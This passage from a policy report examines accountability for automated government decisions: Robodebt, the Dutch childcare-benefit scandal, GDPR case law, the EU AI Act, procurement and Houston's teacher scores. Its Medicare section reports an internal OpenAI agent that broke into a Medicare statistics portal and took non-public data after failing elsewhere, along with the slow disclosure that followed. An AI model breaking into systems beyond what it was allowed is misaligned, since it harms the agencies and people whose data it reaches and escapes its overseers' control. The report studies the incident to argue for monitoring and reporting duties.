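Australia went further than Michigan in questioning the people in charge. A royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, held 46 days of hearings and heard 115 witnesses. Its head, former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denied. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), on the legal blog barnoldlaw, reports that the commission also criticised the offices of the Information Commissioner and the Ombudsman, two of the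 watchdogs that might have stopped the scheme.

JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that a sealed chapter of the commission's final report referred individuals for possible civil and criminal action. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of officials, found that twelve current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times. It could not punish those who had left the service. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the referrals, then reversed its decision in February 2025 after an independent reconsideration.

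### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to prove afterwards what they had paid. The tax authority read the law as all or nothing, so a mother who received €10,000 for a year and could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own contribution could have to repay all of it. The authority also classed many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which denied them a normal repayment plan. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for benefits, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

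From 2013 the authority used a self-learning risk model to help select families' applications for checking. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how applications with the highest scores went to an official who was not told why the score was high. An official who wanted to question a selection therefore had no basis for doing so.

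The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality data had been unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in May 2018 the tax authority still held records of dual nationality for some 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted by early 2014. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, a payment from one part of the state to another.

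*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, blamed the legislature for a harsh law, officials for applying it without regard to individual circumstances, and the courts for failing to protect parents. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

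The government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000. The body handling the claims has since recognised around 40,000 parents, far more than the government first expected, and many have waited years for a full assessment of their losses. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, warned that such a scandal could happen again.

Of the three cases, the Dutch one is the weakest example of a machine making wrong decisions, because officials issued the demands and a legal interpretation made them severe. The model made the injustice unequal by exposing people without Dutch nationality to the harsh rule more often. Removing the model would have spread the checks more fairly, but parents would still have lost a year's benefit over a small gap in their records.

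### Where the blame went

None of the three scandals fits Matthias's argument well. Michigan's software and the Australian calculation followed fixed rules, and anyone who tried either method on a person with irregular earnings could have predicted the result. The Dutch model learned from data, but people had chosen nationality as an indicator. It was hard to single out a culprit because many people had contributed to each failure, but large organisations often have this problem without using learning machines.

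Elish's account also needs to change to fit Michigan's computer-only findings and the Australian notices, where there was no official in the middle to absorb the blame. It fell instead on claimants, whom the state accused of fraud or debt and who had to defend themselves against mistakes they had no part in. Elish's pattern is more likely where an official approves a machine's output, as in Detroit.

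The deploying authority answered in all three cases, but only after lawsuits, journalism or pressure from legislators forced it to. The Australian and Dutch inquiries were also able to produce explanations, because the people who made the choices could still testify and the rules were simple enough to reconstruct.

If an AI agent judged each late claimant's excuse, the reasons for a refusal could be much harder to reconstruct. The authority would still be liable for a wrong refusal, but it might have no rule to show and no official who remembers the reasoning. Legal liability does not close this part of the responsibility gap, which concerns explanation more than blame. An authority could reduce the gap by not letting software make any decision that the authority cannot justify afterwards from the evidence and the law.

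### What a person needs to challenge a decision

*Contestability* is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. It requires a formal right of appeal, but the person also needs to know about the decision in time, understand the grounds for it, and reach a human who can alter it. When the state accuses her or takes money back, the state should have to prove its case.

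In Michigan, notice failed for Teddy Broe, another claimant in the Bauserman lawsuit. He did not object at first, and the agency's demand rose above $8,000 with penalties and interest. In April 2015 he wrote to explain that he had not received the agency's earlier messages. This kind of failure is especially dangerous when a program treats silence as an admission, because the program cannot distinguish a guilty claimant from one who never saw the letter. An office could require proof that a person has seen the notice, or a second attempt by another route, before silence has any effect.

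Authorities have to explain both the general method behind an automated decision and how it was applied in the individual case. French law requires them to tell people how much and in what way an algorithm contributed to a decision, what data it used, where the data came from, and what its parameters were. Kastanas and Pavlidis note that this duty applies even if the algorithm only assisted an official. They also describe a ruling by the Dutch Council of State that authorities must promptly disclose the main choices behind an automated system without waiting to be asked. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting social fraud, partly because it was not transparent enough.

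A person who can change an automated decision must also be able to suspend its effects while an objection is pending. Bauserman objected on time, but the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, and the agency took his tax refund before anyone had decided whether he was right. A rule that suspends collection until a human has ruled on the objection would have prevented this. The state would lose some money it was owed, mainly from people who object to gain time.

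The burden of proof made the largest visible difference. When Michigan reopened cases based on averaged wages, it reversed them unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often did not, and many accusations were overturned. Australia had instead asked people to disprove debts that could be several years old. Someone who had thrown away her payslips could lose even though the department had no evidence for its figure.

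Still, the state need not always carry the burden of proof. A tenant who applies for housing benefit normally has to show that she qualifies, because she holds the lease and the payslips. Requiring the Dutch parents to prove their costs was also ordinary. It became unjust because a small gap in the paperwork led to a huge repayment demand, and because the authority often did not tell parents which document was missing.

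Even good procedures for challenging individual decisions will leave most errors uncorrected if few people use them. In Michigan, people appealed 4,955 of the 67,739 findings from the MiDAS period, or about 7%. The agency later reversed 43,928 of the 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings. Correcting the rest depended on the state agreeing to reopen all the cases, which it did after Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for a full review.

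A legal duty could make such reviews routine. If a tribunal or an official found that a program had applied a wrong rule to one person, the authority would have to find everyone else to whom it had applied that rule and correct their cases. This is easier with software than with paper files, since a fixed program treats the same data in the same way and the authority can search its records. Complying would have cost the Australian government a lot after the first tribunal defeats in 2017, but much less than the eventual settlements. The authority would need a right to appeal first, or one tribunal member's mistake could force it to reopen thousands of correct decisions.

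### Article 22 and the European Court

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It allows them if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed, or EU or national law authorises it. Public authorities mostly rely on legal authorisation, as German tax offices do. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

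In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder to escape the rule through token human involvement. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about it. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

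The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a loan. Otherwise the law would leave applicants without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe one if it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling therefore addresses one version of the responsibility gap by placing duties on the party that has the information.

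*SCHUFA* concerned a private company, but Article 22 also covers public authorities, except in police work, which has separate rules. A benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a fraud score could be making automated decisions in the legal sense, even if an official signs each one. The court's test is sounder than the American test of whether an output is the "principal basis" for a decision, because it looks at actual reliance. But the court did not say how strong the reliance must be. It is also unclear whether selecting a family for investigation, as the Dutch model did, affects the family significantly enough to count as an automated decision under Article 22.

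In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her too risky. Another provision of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the company must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides.

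Such "what if" explanations suit a tenant who wants to know whether her income or her household size led to a refusal. They are less useful when the rule itself is wrong. If the Australian department had truthfully told a person that she would have had no debt on a lower annual income, she still would not have known that the calculation was unlawful. It would have helped her more to be told "we divided your yearly income by 26 and assumed that you earned this amount every fortnight", because anyone with irregular earnings could see what was wrong with that method.

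### Reform in the United Kingdom and Australia

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU and then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old rule still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin. For most others, an organisation may now let software decide alone without relying on one of the three exceptions, as long as it informs people about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and arranges for a human to intervene. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers specify by regulation what this means.

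One argument for the change is that a ban encourages organisations to hide automation behind a token reviewer, while conditional permission lets them admit to it. The British safeguards also provide most of what contestability requires. But they help only after a person notices a problem and complains, and Michigan's appeal rate suggests this may seldom happen. They also depend on organisations recognising that the rules apply to them. In March 2026 the UK's data protection regulator reported that most of the more than 30 employers it had examined did not realise they were making solely automated decisions.

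Australia has been slow to act on its royal commission's call for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under the proposed framework, authorities would have to explain in plain language when and how they automate decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. A separate body would monitor and audit the systems. The government agreed in November 2023 to pursue a framework and held a public consultation a year later, but it had passed no general law on automated government decisions by the end of 2025.

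From 10 December 2026, a narrower change in privacy law will require government agencies and many companies to describe in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and what personal information the programs use. This could help journalists and campaign groups find such systems, but it does not give an affected person the reasons for the decision in her case.

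In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the national government, reported a similar failure in automated penalties for jobseekers. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but nobody had updated the automated process. The state unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people before it stopped in 2024.

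## How states and non-state actors divide the work of governing AI

Lawyers, tribunals, journalists and campaign groups did much to correct the failures in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, but none of them could correct the failures alone. A journalist can find a wrong rule but cannot repeal it, and when a tribunal cancels one debt, that does not identify everyone else who owes nothing. Governing AI consists of several tasks that different parties can do, so there is no single answer to whether the state or industry should do it.

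### Five governance tasks

*Setting aims* means deciding what a system must achieve and what it must never do. A parliament might decide that software may not refuse a benefit for reasons the claimant cannot find out. *Writing detailed rules* means turning those aims into requirements that engineers can build to and testers can measure, such as what a refusal letter must contain. *Checking* means finding out whether a system follows the rules, and *enforcing* means making whoever breaks them stop or pay. *Redress* means putting things right for the person the system harmed.

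Governing AI takes different strengths for different tasks, and no ministry, company or campaign group has them all. Those who set the aims need a mandate from the people affected. Those who write the rules need technical knowledge, those who check a system need access to it and independence from whoever runs it, and those who enforce the rules need the power to compel. Redress is of little use unless people without money or a lawyer can get it.

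Neglecting one task can undermine the others. Under Robodebt, tribunals gave redress to people who appealed, but nobody enforced the tribunals' reading of the law for everyone else.

### State regulation, co-regulation and self-regulation

Political scientists now widely use a diagram from *The Governance Triangle* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) to show who governs what. States occupy one corner, firms another, and non-governmental organisations, trade unions and socially responsible investors share the third. A rule-making scheme's position depends on the part each group plays in running it. A treaty lies at the state corner and a company's own code at the firm corner. A label that retailers and campaign groups run together lies between their two corners, far from the state.

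The triangle helps distinguish the main forms of governance. Under *state regulation*, public bodies set the aims, write the rules and enforce them. Under *industry self-regulation*, companies do all three themselves or through an association. This differs from a machine or a public office checking its own work. Under *co-regulation*, which lies between the two, the state sets binding aims and private bodies write or check the detailed rules.

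| Task | State regulation | Co-regulation | Industry self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | Parliament | Parliament | Companies |
| Writing detailed rules | Ministry or regulator | Often a standards body | Industry association |
| Checking | Public inspectors | Private auditors, a regulator or both | The company, or an auditor it hires |
| Enforcing | Regulator and courts | Regulator and courts | Loss of membership or a label |
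| Redress | Courts and ombudsmen | Courts and ombudsmen | Complaints office, if there is one |

Real arrangements rarely fit one column exactly. For instance, companies that regulate themselves are still subject to general law, so someone they harm may be able to sue.

Abbott and Snidal developed the triangle to study rules for multinational companies on labour, human rights and the environment. In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2010), they observe that most of the newer schemes were private and voluntary. Companies joined in response to public campaigns, to protect their reputations, or because the changes also raised profits. Some adopted largely symbolic codes to prevent binding rules, and critics exposed several of these codes as shams.

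Abbott and Snidal want states and international organisations to *orchestrate* private schemes, that is, to steer private rule-makers rather than replace them or write every rule themselves. A government can do this with its authority, for example by requiring companies to meet a private standard, or by softer means, such as bringing the parties together or endorsing the better schemes. Abbott and Snidal found too little of either and called the shortage an "orchestration deficit".

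The triangle is awkward for public administration because it shows the state only as a rule-maker, not as a user of AI. When a ministry writes a code for its own use of AI, the code belongs at the state corner, even though the ministry is controlling itself. That corner must therefore be divided at least into the bodies that run AI systems and the institutions, such as courts and parliaments, that can hold those bodies to account.

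### What governments have planned

Two studies of national AI strategies found that governments mix these forms, and that they often leave unclear who does what.

Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, collected 1,829 policy measures from the strategies of 22 countries and the EU. They sorted governments into four types by whether they intervene strongly or weakly and whether they mainly promote AI or mainly limit its risks. An *entrepreneurial* state invests in the technology, a *market-oriented* state leaves promotion to companies, a *regulatory* state limits risks by law, and a *self-regulation-promoting* state encourages industry to limit risks itself.

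No government matched a type perfectly, so the researchers scored how closely each strategy resembled each of the four types. Thirteen strategies leaned towards the entrepreneurial type and thirteen towards the regulatory type, including ten that leaned towards both. Governments therefore often combined promotion and regulation, contrary to the common claim that they must choose between them. Six strategies, including those of the United States and Sweden, leaned towards both the market-oriented and self-regulating types.

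Direct public investment was by far the most common tool in the strategies, with 816 measures, compared with 158 laws or other hard regulations and 63 measures on certificates, labels and standards. About a fifth of all measures referred to responsible use of AI, and this share differed little between types of state. About 5% of measures gave affected people a say.

These are counts of plans, in which a law has the same weight as a programme of hackathons. They also predicted poorly in at least one important case. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, although its strategy had scored only 0.51 out of 1 for the regulatory type, the lowest score that still counted as a resemblance.

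In *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, Radu (2021) read fewer strategies but looked more closely at who wrote them. Of the twelve, all but the Chinese and American strategies emphasised ethical principles over binding rules. Industry was prominent from the start. South Korea's committee on new technology had 25 members from the private sector and five government officials. Company representatives generally made up at least a third of the bodies that governments created to oversee AI, while campaign and rights groups were less well represented.

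Radu also found that the strategies did not define the roles of public and private bodies, or state who makes the rules and for how long. She believes this vagueness was deliberate, because it left governments and companies free to rearrange their roles later. The strategies may also have been vague because governments had not yet decided, and we can't tell from their wording which explanation is right. Either way, people with complaints need to know whom to approach.

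*Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) compares documents from the United States, the EU and China that date from 2020 to early 2025. The United States feared falling behind in innovation, the EU feared a loss of public trust, and China feared instability. Even so, all three had begun to move towards lighter rules after 2024, putting innovation ahead of precaution. Australia, by contrast, has planned stricter rules since the Medicare incident of 2026.

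### The case for public rules

In *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, the philosopher Thomas Ferretti argues for putting the state first. He starts from John Rawls and Samuel Scheffler's idea of a division of moral labour. People in a free society disagree about what is right. If public institutions take charge of justice, individuals and companies can pursue their own aims as long as they support those institutions and follow the rules.

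Ferretti gives three reasons why governments are better placed than companies to govern AI. First, democratic procedures can make a disputed decision legitimate, and governments are better able to make their decisions public and answer for them. Second, governments can compel everyone to comply, whereas a company can abandon its own code. Third, governments can gather information and coordinate action across a whole economy. His main example of the legitimacy argument is Facebook, whose software removes posts it classifies as hate speech or false news. People disagree about what belongs in those categories, so he doubts that the company should settle the question alone.

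He accepts that real governments may be unfair, absent or slow. Companies then have to do more, but their first duty is to improve the public rules by supporting binding laws and giving lawmakers the information they need. They may regulate themselves only when this is impossible.

Ferretti makes a strong argument about setting and enforcing aims, but says much less about who should design the test for a fraud score. The argument also needs adjusting where the government runs the software. Australia's elected government had all the legitimacy Ferretti asks for, yet it ran an unlawful debt scheme for years. Giving public rules priority is convincing in such cases only if parliaments make the rules and courts or independent regulators apply them, because a ministry that has bought a system and committed its budget to it is no more impartial than the supplier.

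### Knowledge, speed and capture

Supporters of a market-oriented approach argue that governments are too slow and know too little about AI to regulate it well, and that binding rules hold back useful products. They are right about the gap in knowledge, since a supplier usually understands its own model better than a regulator does.

A company can share its knowledge without also setting the aims. A supplier can tell a regulator that its model misreads 3% of leases, but it has no special insight into whether it is acceptable for an office to wrongly refuse three tenants in a hundred, because that is not a technical question.

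A company can write a code of conduct in a week but can drop it just as fast. The German Constitutional Court saw the same weakness in the limits that Hesse's police had set for themselves. A quick code may still be better than nothing until legislators pass a law, as long as companies do not use it to argue against one.

Shared control might combine the strengths of each side, but it can also end in *capture*, where a body that should control an industry comes to serve it. This can happen without bribery. If only companies employ the experts, a regulator will take its facts, and gradually its sense of what is reasonable, from the companies. Radu's figures on committee seats are a warning sign but do not prove capture, since an industry member may argue against industry. A committee without industry members would also know less.

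Partners check each other only if they want different things. A supplier and a housing office both want their new system to go live, so they have little reason to challenge each other, however carefully they divide the tasks. A tenants' group, an auditor who can publish, or a rival supplier has a reason to look for faults. Civil society groups, though weaker than the state and firms, may therefore matter most in public administration, but a tenants' group can only find faults if it can see how the system works.

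### Checks among four actors

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a broader set of checks and balances. They divide society into people, the state, enterprises and, more controversially, certain AI systems. They would treat an AI system as an actor if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass it. This describes how the system functions and does not make it a person, just as the law treats a company as a single party without implying that it has a mind.

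Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think existing law fails because it treats AI by analogy with things such as products, platforms or infrastructure, and each analogy captures some risks but misses others. They propose instead tracking five kinds of power among the four actors: economic power, physical power, formal authority, influence over what people believe, and influence over the stories they tell. They then want institutions modelled on federalism and the separation of powers to stop any actor from gaining too much power.

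The test for an actor fits old software surprisingly well. People who received Robodebt notices had to respond to the calculation, treat its result as a decision and fight hard to get round it, though it was only a division by 26. The calculation lacked qualities on their list such as opacity and learning from vast amounts of data, so they might not count it. But the test is more informative than the list for a benefits claimant, because it shows how much power an office has given its software.

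It is harder to see how an AI system could be a party to checks and balances. A court can resist a ministry because it has its own legal mandate and its judges have secure posts. Nobody can vote an AI system out or fine it, and the company or office that configures it can change whatever checks it performs. Officials who come to speak of the system as a separate actor may also find it easier to blame. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues intend the opposite, since they want the law to recognize where power lies and allocate responsibility accordingly.

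The proposal also removes the corner that Abbott and Snidal gave to civil society, and counts universities and campaign groups as part of whichever main actor funds them or holds them to account. This is a useful reminder that a research institute that depends on company grants may not be independent. It is less helpful for deciding who should do the checking, because whether anyone goes to court can depend on whether the claimant is an individual or an organised group with lawyers. For example, a campaign group brought the case that limited the EU's use of passenger data.

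### Technical standards under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is an example of co-regulation. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, record-keeping and effective human oversight, but seldom specifies what level is sufficient. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write standards that supply the details. Companies do not have to follow the standards, but if they do, authorities must presume that their systems meet the requirements the standards cover, which gives companies a strong reason to follow them.

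Private bodies also do much of the checking. For most kinds of high-risk system that public authorities use, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system. Public authorities then enforce the Act and can impose fines. On the triangle, the Act as a whole is close to the state corner, but its detailed rules and first checks are much closer to the firm corner.

The arrangement draws on industry expertise, because engineers there know how to measure a system's error rate. It has also made the state dependent on a private timetable. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committees did not finish in time. The EU has since postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, and the Commission cited the missing standards as one reason for delay. The Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if standards are late or inadequate,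 but this protects the state only if the Commission has enough staff to write them.

Standards committees are less suited to questions about rights. They can specify how to test whether a system makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another, but how large a difference the law should tolerate is a political choice. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues criticise the Act's wider approach, which borrows from product safety law and examines particular uses after companies have made the main design choices. A safety standard for toasters can aim to prevent all burns, but an asylum system will make some mistakes, and people will disagree about which are worse.

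Participation in standards committees is open in principle, but sending an expert to meetings for several years costs money, which favours large companies. Radu noted that a few American and Chinese technology firms were already prominent in the industry bodies that write AI standards. The Commission could reduce the imbalance by paying for civil society experts and by keeping questions about acceptable harm out of the committees.

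Affected people also need to be able to read the rules. Standards bodies usually sell their documents, so a claimant would have to pay to learn what a lawful system must do. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a case about toy safety, that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. As a treaty, it is mainly a form of state governance, but it treats public and private actors differently.

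States that join the convention must apply its principles to their public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, so a ministry remains bound when it hires a company to run its benefits software. For all other private activity, a state may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. One member could therefore bind its banks and employers by law while another relied mainly on guidance.

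The compromise made it easier for countries with different legal traditions to join. Its weakness is that the line between the two groups is sometimes unclear. A contractor who decides claims for an authority is clearly acting on its behalf. This is less clear for a company that sells the same credit score to banks, landlords and a housing office, and has never agreed to perform a public task.

The convention also leaves enforcement to its members. They must provide remedies, set up oversight and report to one another, but no international court hears complaints under it. It is therefore better at helping governments agree on shared aims than at making a reluctant government meet them.

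### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence lies much closer to the firm corner, although a president signed it. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that the companies would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

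Under the accord, government and companies set the aims together, and the companies apply them. An outside auditor checks their work, a safeguard that many private codes lack. The accord includes no penalty for companies that ignore the auditor and no redress for people harmed by a company's system. Civil society groups were not parties to it.

In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the president's role is the softer kind of orchestration, in which a government brings companies together and lends its prestige. This can work if companies fear for their reputation or expect a law to follow. The threat of a law is weak here, because Trump spoke against strict rules in the same month.

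A company that chooses, pays and can dismiss its auditor has influence over the report, and an auditor who can report only to the company's board has little power. A law can remove these weaknesses by setting minimum standards for auditors, requiring them to report serious faults to a regulator, and punishing companies that mislead them. Such a law makes the audit a form of co-regulation, even if the same accountants do the work.

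The accord also offers little help to a citizen who receives a wrong benefit decision, because it covers the companies that develop powerful models rather than the offices that use them to make decisions. A model could pass every security audit and still misread a document such as a tenant's lease.

### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

In an incident in Australia in June 2026, only the company involved, OpenAI, knew that something had gone wrong. It had asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get private data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later reported finding no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

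Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and messages, tabled in parliament by the government, that show how slowly news of the incident spread. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed an inbox for security tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

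| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI may have found the incident somewhat earlier than 12 August, which would shorten the first delay and lengthen the second. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the break-in when he met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report relaying Guardian Australia.

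Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. He said staff had treated the matter as a technical problem and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, a Polish report on the hearing, adds that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for forbidden internet use. Kwon said these changes allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had searched hundreds of millions of records for similar break-ins to Australian government services and found none. Outsiders cannot easily confirm either account, which is the basic weakness of self-reporting.

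Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both companies told parliament that notification was at their own discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty. Their support for a legal duty fits Ferretti's advice that companies should support binding rules. However, it came only after the embarrassment, and OpenAI could have reported the break-in in August without a law requiring it.

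There was no enforcement either. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australian police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no current law, but without an investigation that claim was not tested. OpenAI is not expected to face consequences.

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid government review. He announced a regulator that could test models independently and impose significant penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. He described the reporting of AI incidents as mandatory, but the review had asked the government only to consider requiring it (UA.News, *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian). Other duties under consideration include safety controls throughout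 a model's development and use, independent assessments, and published safety frameworks. Ministers are also considering a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm.

A reporting duty alone would have shortened only one of the three delays. If the law had required OpenAI to report within 48 hours of its August record, the email would have arrived about 27 days sooner, but the government would still have learned of the break-in nearly two months after it happened. Shortening the first delay requires companies to monitor their agents while they run, or agencies to detect intruders themselves. Services Australia began its investigation only after the email arrived.

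The details of the reporting duty also affect whether companies look for incidents. If the deadline starts when a company learns of an incident, a company can avoid missing it by never reviewing its records. A law could counter this by requiring regular reviews and by treating a prompt report more leniently than a concealed incident. Head Topics reports that companies are expected to receive some protection from penalties if they report in time, though the government has not settled how long they will have. The regulator would also need the power to inspect records without a report, because otherwise it would seldom learn of incidents that companies failed to report.

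The state was responsible for the last nine days. National standards due by the end of 2026 are supposed to establish a proper channel for reports, which should keep future warnings from going to an inbox that staff check once a day.

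## Private suppliers inside public decisions

Outsiders can apply to join the meetings where technical standards are written. When a public authority buys software, the supplier may decide equally important questions alone, through software settings that nobody outside the company reads.

### How a purchase settles policy

Suppose a housing office buys a program that scores claims for fraud, and the supplier sets it to flag every claim that scores 70 or more. It flags 400 of 10,000 claims, and 100 of those turn out to be fraudulent. With the threshold at 60, it would flag 900, including 130 fraudulent ones. The lower threshold would therefore catch 30 more fraudulent claims but put 470 more honest households under investigation. A council or parliament should decide whether that is worthwhile, but the supplier's engineer has already decided by setting the threshold at 70.

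The supplier also picks the training data, so the score may reflect the suspicions of another city's investigators. It decides whether the program treats a missing payslip as no income or as a reason to refuse. A later update may rank the same claims differently.

When a US agency makes a general rule that binds the public, it normally has to publish a draft, consider comments and give reasons. Purchasing law instead aims mainly for fair competition among bidders and value for money. A company that loses a software contract can protest, but the claimants the software will score usually cannot.

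Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that public bodies make policy through such purchases without treating it as policy. One example is COMPAS, the sentencing score in the Loomis case. Women on average reoffend less often than men, so a score that ignores sex will tend to overstate the risk that women pose, while one that adjusts for sex may give a man a higher risk score than a woman with the same record. According to *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, a summary of the argument in The Regulatory Review, it was not evident that the state had deliberated about whether to adjust for sex, either when it bought the software or when its courts used it. The vendor seems to have made the choice. US administrative law requires agencies to have defensible grounds for such choices and to explain their reasoning openly, and a price comparison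 meets neither requirement.

*Procurement As Policy* proposes two remedies. "Political visibility" means that the public and its representatives can see the policy choices in time to influence them. "Contestable design" means that the software exposes the settings that embody value judgements and keeps people involved as the software changes. The housing office would publish the threshold and the rule for missing payslips before it signed the contract, and its staff could later change both.

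A duty to consult the public on every software purchase would leave small authorities stuck with their old software. The duty could instead cover only settings that affect who receives money or who faces investigation. Government programmers choose such settings too, but when an authority buys its software, the people who chose them work for a supplier and may claim information about them as their property.

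Some AI also reaches local governments without a normal tender, a problem that Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government* raises. This could happen through a free trial or a new feature in software that a city already licenses. A duty that applied when software first affects decisions about people would cover both cases.

### Buying a tool or handing over authority

A public authority can buy a tool without giving away any public power. If a housing office specifies a rule, has a contractor program it and tests the result, the contractor has built a tool, even if its staff wrote every line. The office has handed over power when the contractor's own choices determine outcomes that the office cannot justify without the contractor.

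A contract may describe software as "decision support" whether it assists a caseworker or replaces her judgment. Her explanation for refusing a tenant is a more useful guide than the contract's wording. If she can explain the refusal from the statute and the tenant's papers, she is using the software as a tool. If she can say only that the score was 74 and that the company keeps the calculation secret, the company has in effect made the decision. The office remains legally liable either way.

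### Dependence on information: Houston's teachers

In 2011 the Houston school district licensed a program called EVAAS from SAS, a software company that Michigan claimants later sued over MiDAS. Courthouse News reports that EVAAS compared the test results of a teacher's students with the statewide average for that grade or course. The district changed its policy to allow dismissing teachers for low EVAAS scores, and set goals for removing those the program rated ineffective.

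SAS treated its equations, source code and underlying data as trade secrets. Midpage's case summary, *Houston Federation of Teachers*, reports that the district did not audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not replicate their own. Scores were also hard to correct. According to the federal court's *Amended Summary Judgment* (2017), the district had explained that changing one teacher's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might alter everyone else's score.

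The teachers' union and several teachers sued, and the court allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go forward. *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017) quotes the central holding that if a public agency bases high-stakes employment decisions on secret algorithms incompatible with minimum due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the ...". Under this holding, SAS could keep its algorithms secret, but the district could not use them to dismiss people.

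This solution is attractive because it puts the burden of secrecy on the buyer: an authority that wants to act on a score must buy one it can explain. The case ended in a settlement, which the American Federation of Teachers said stopped dismissals based on such scores because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standards. That is the winning side's account, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. Still, the court's reasoning could extend to benefits, since US law also protects people who already receive welfare payments from losing them without fair procedure.

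### Dependence on skills: New York's chatbot

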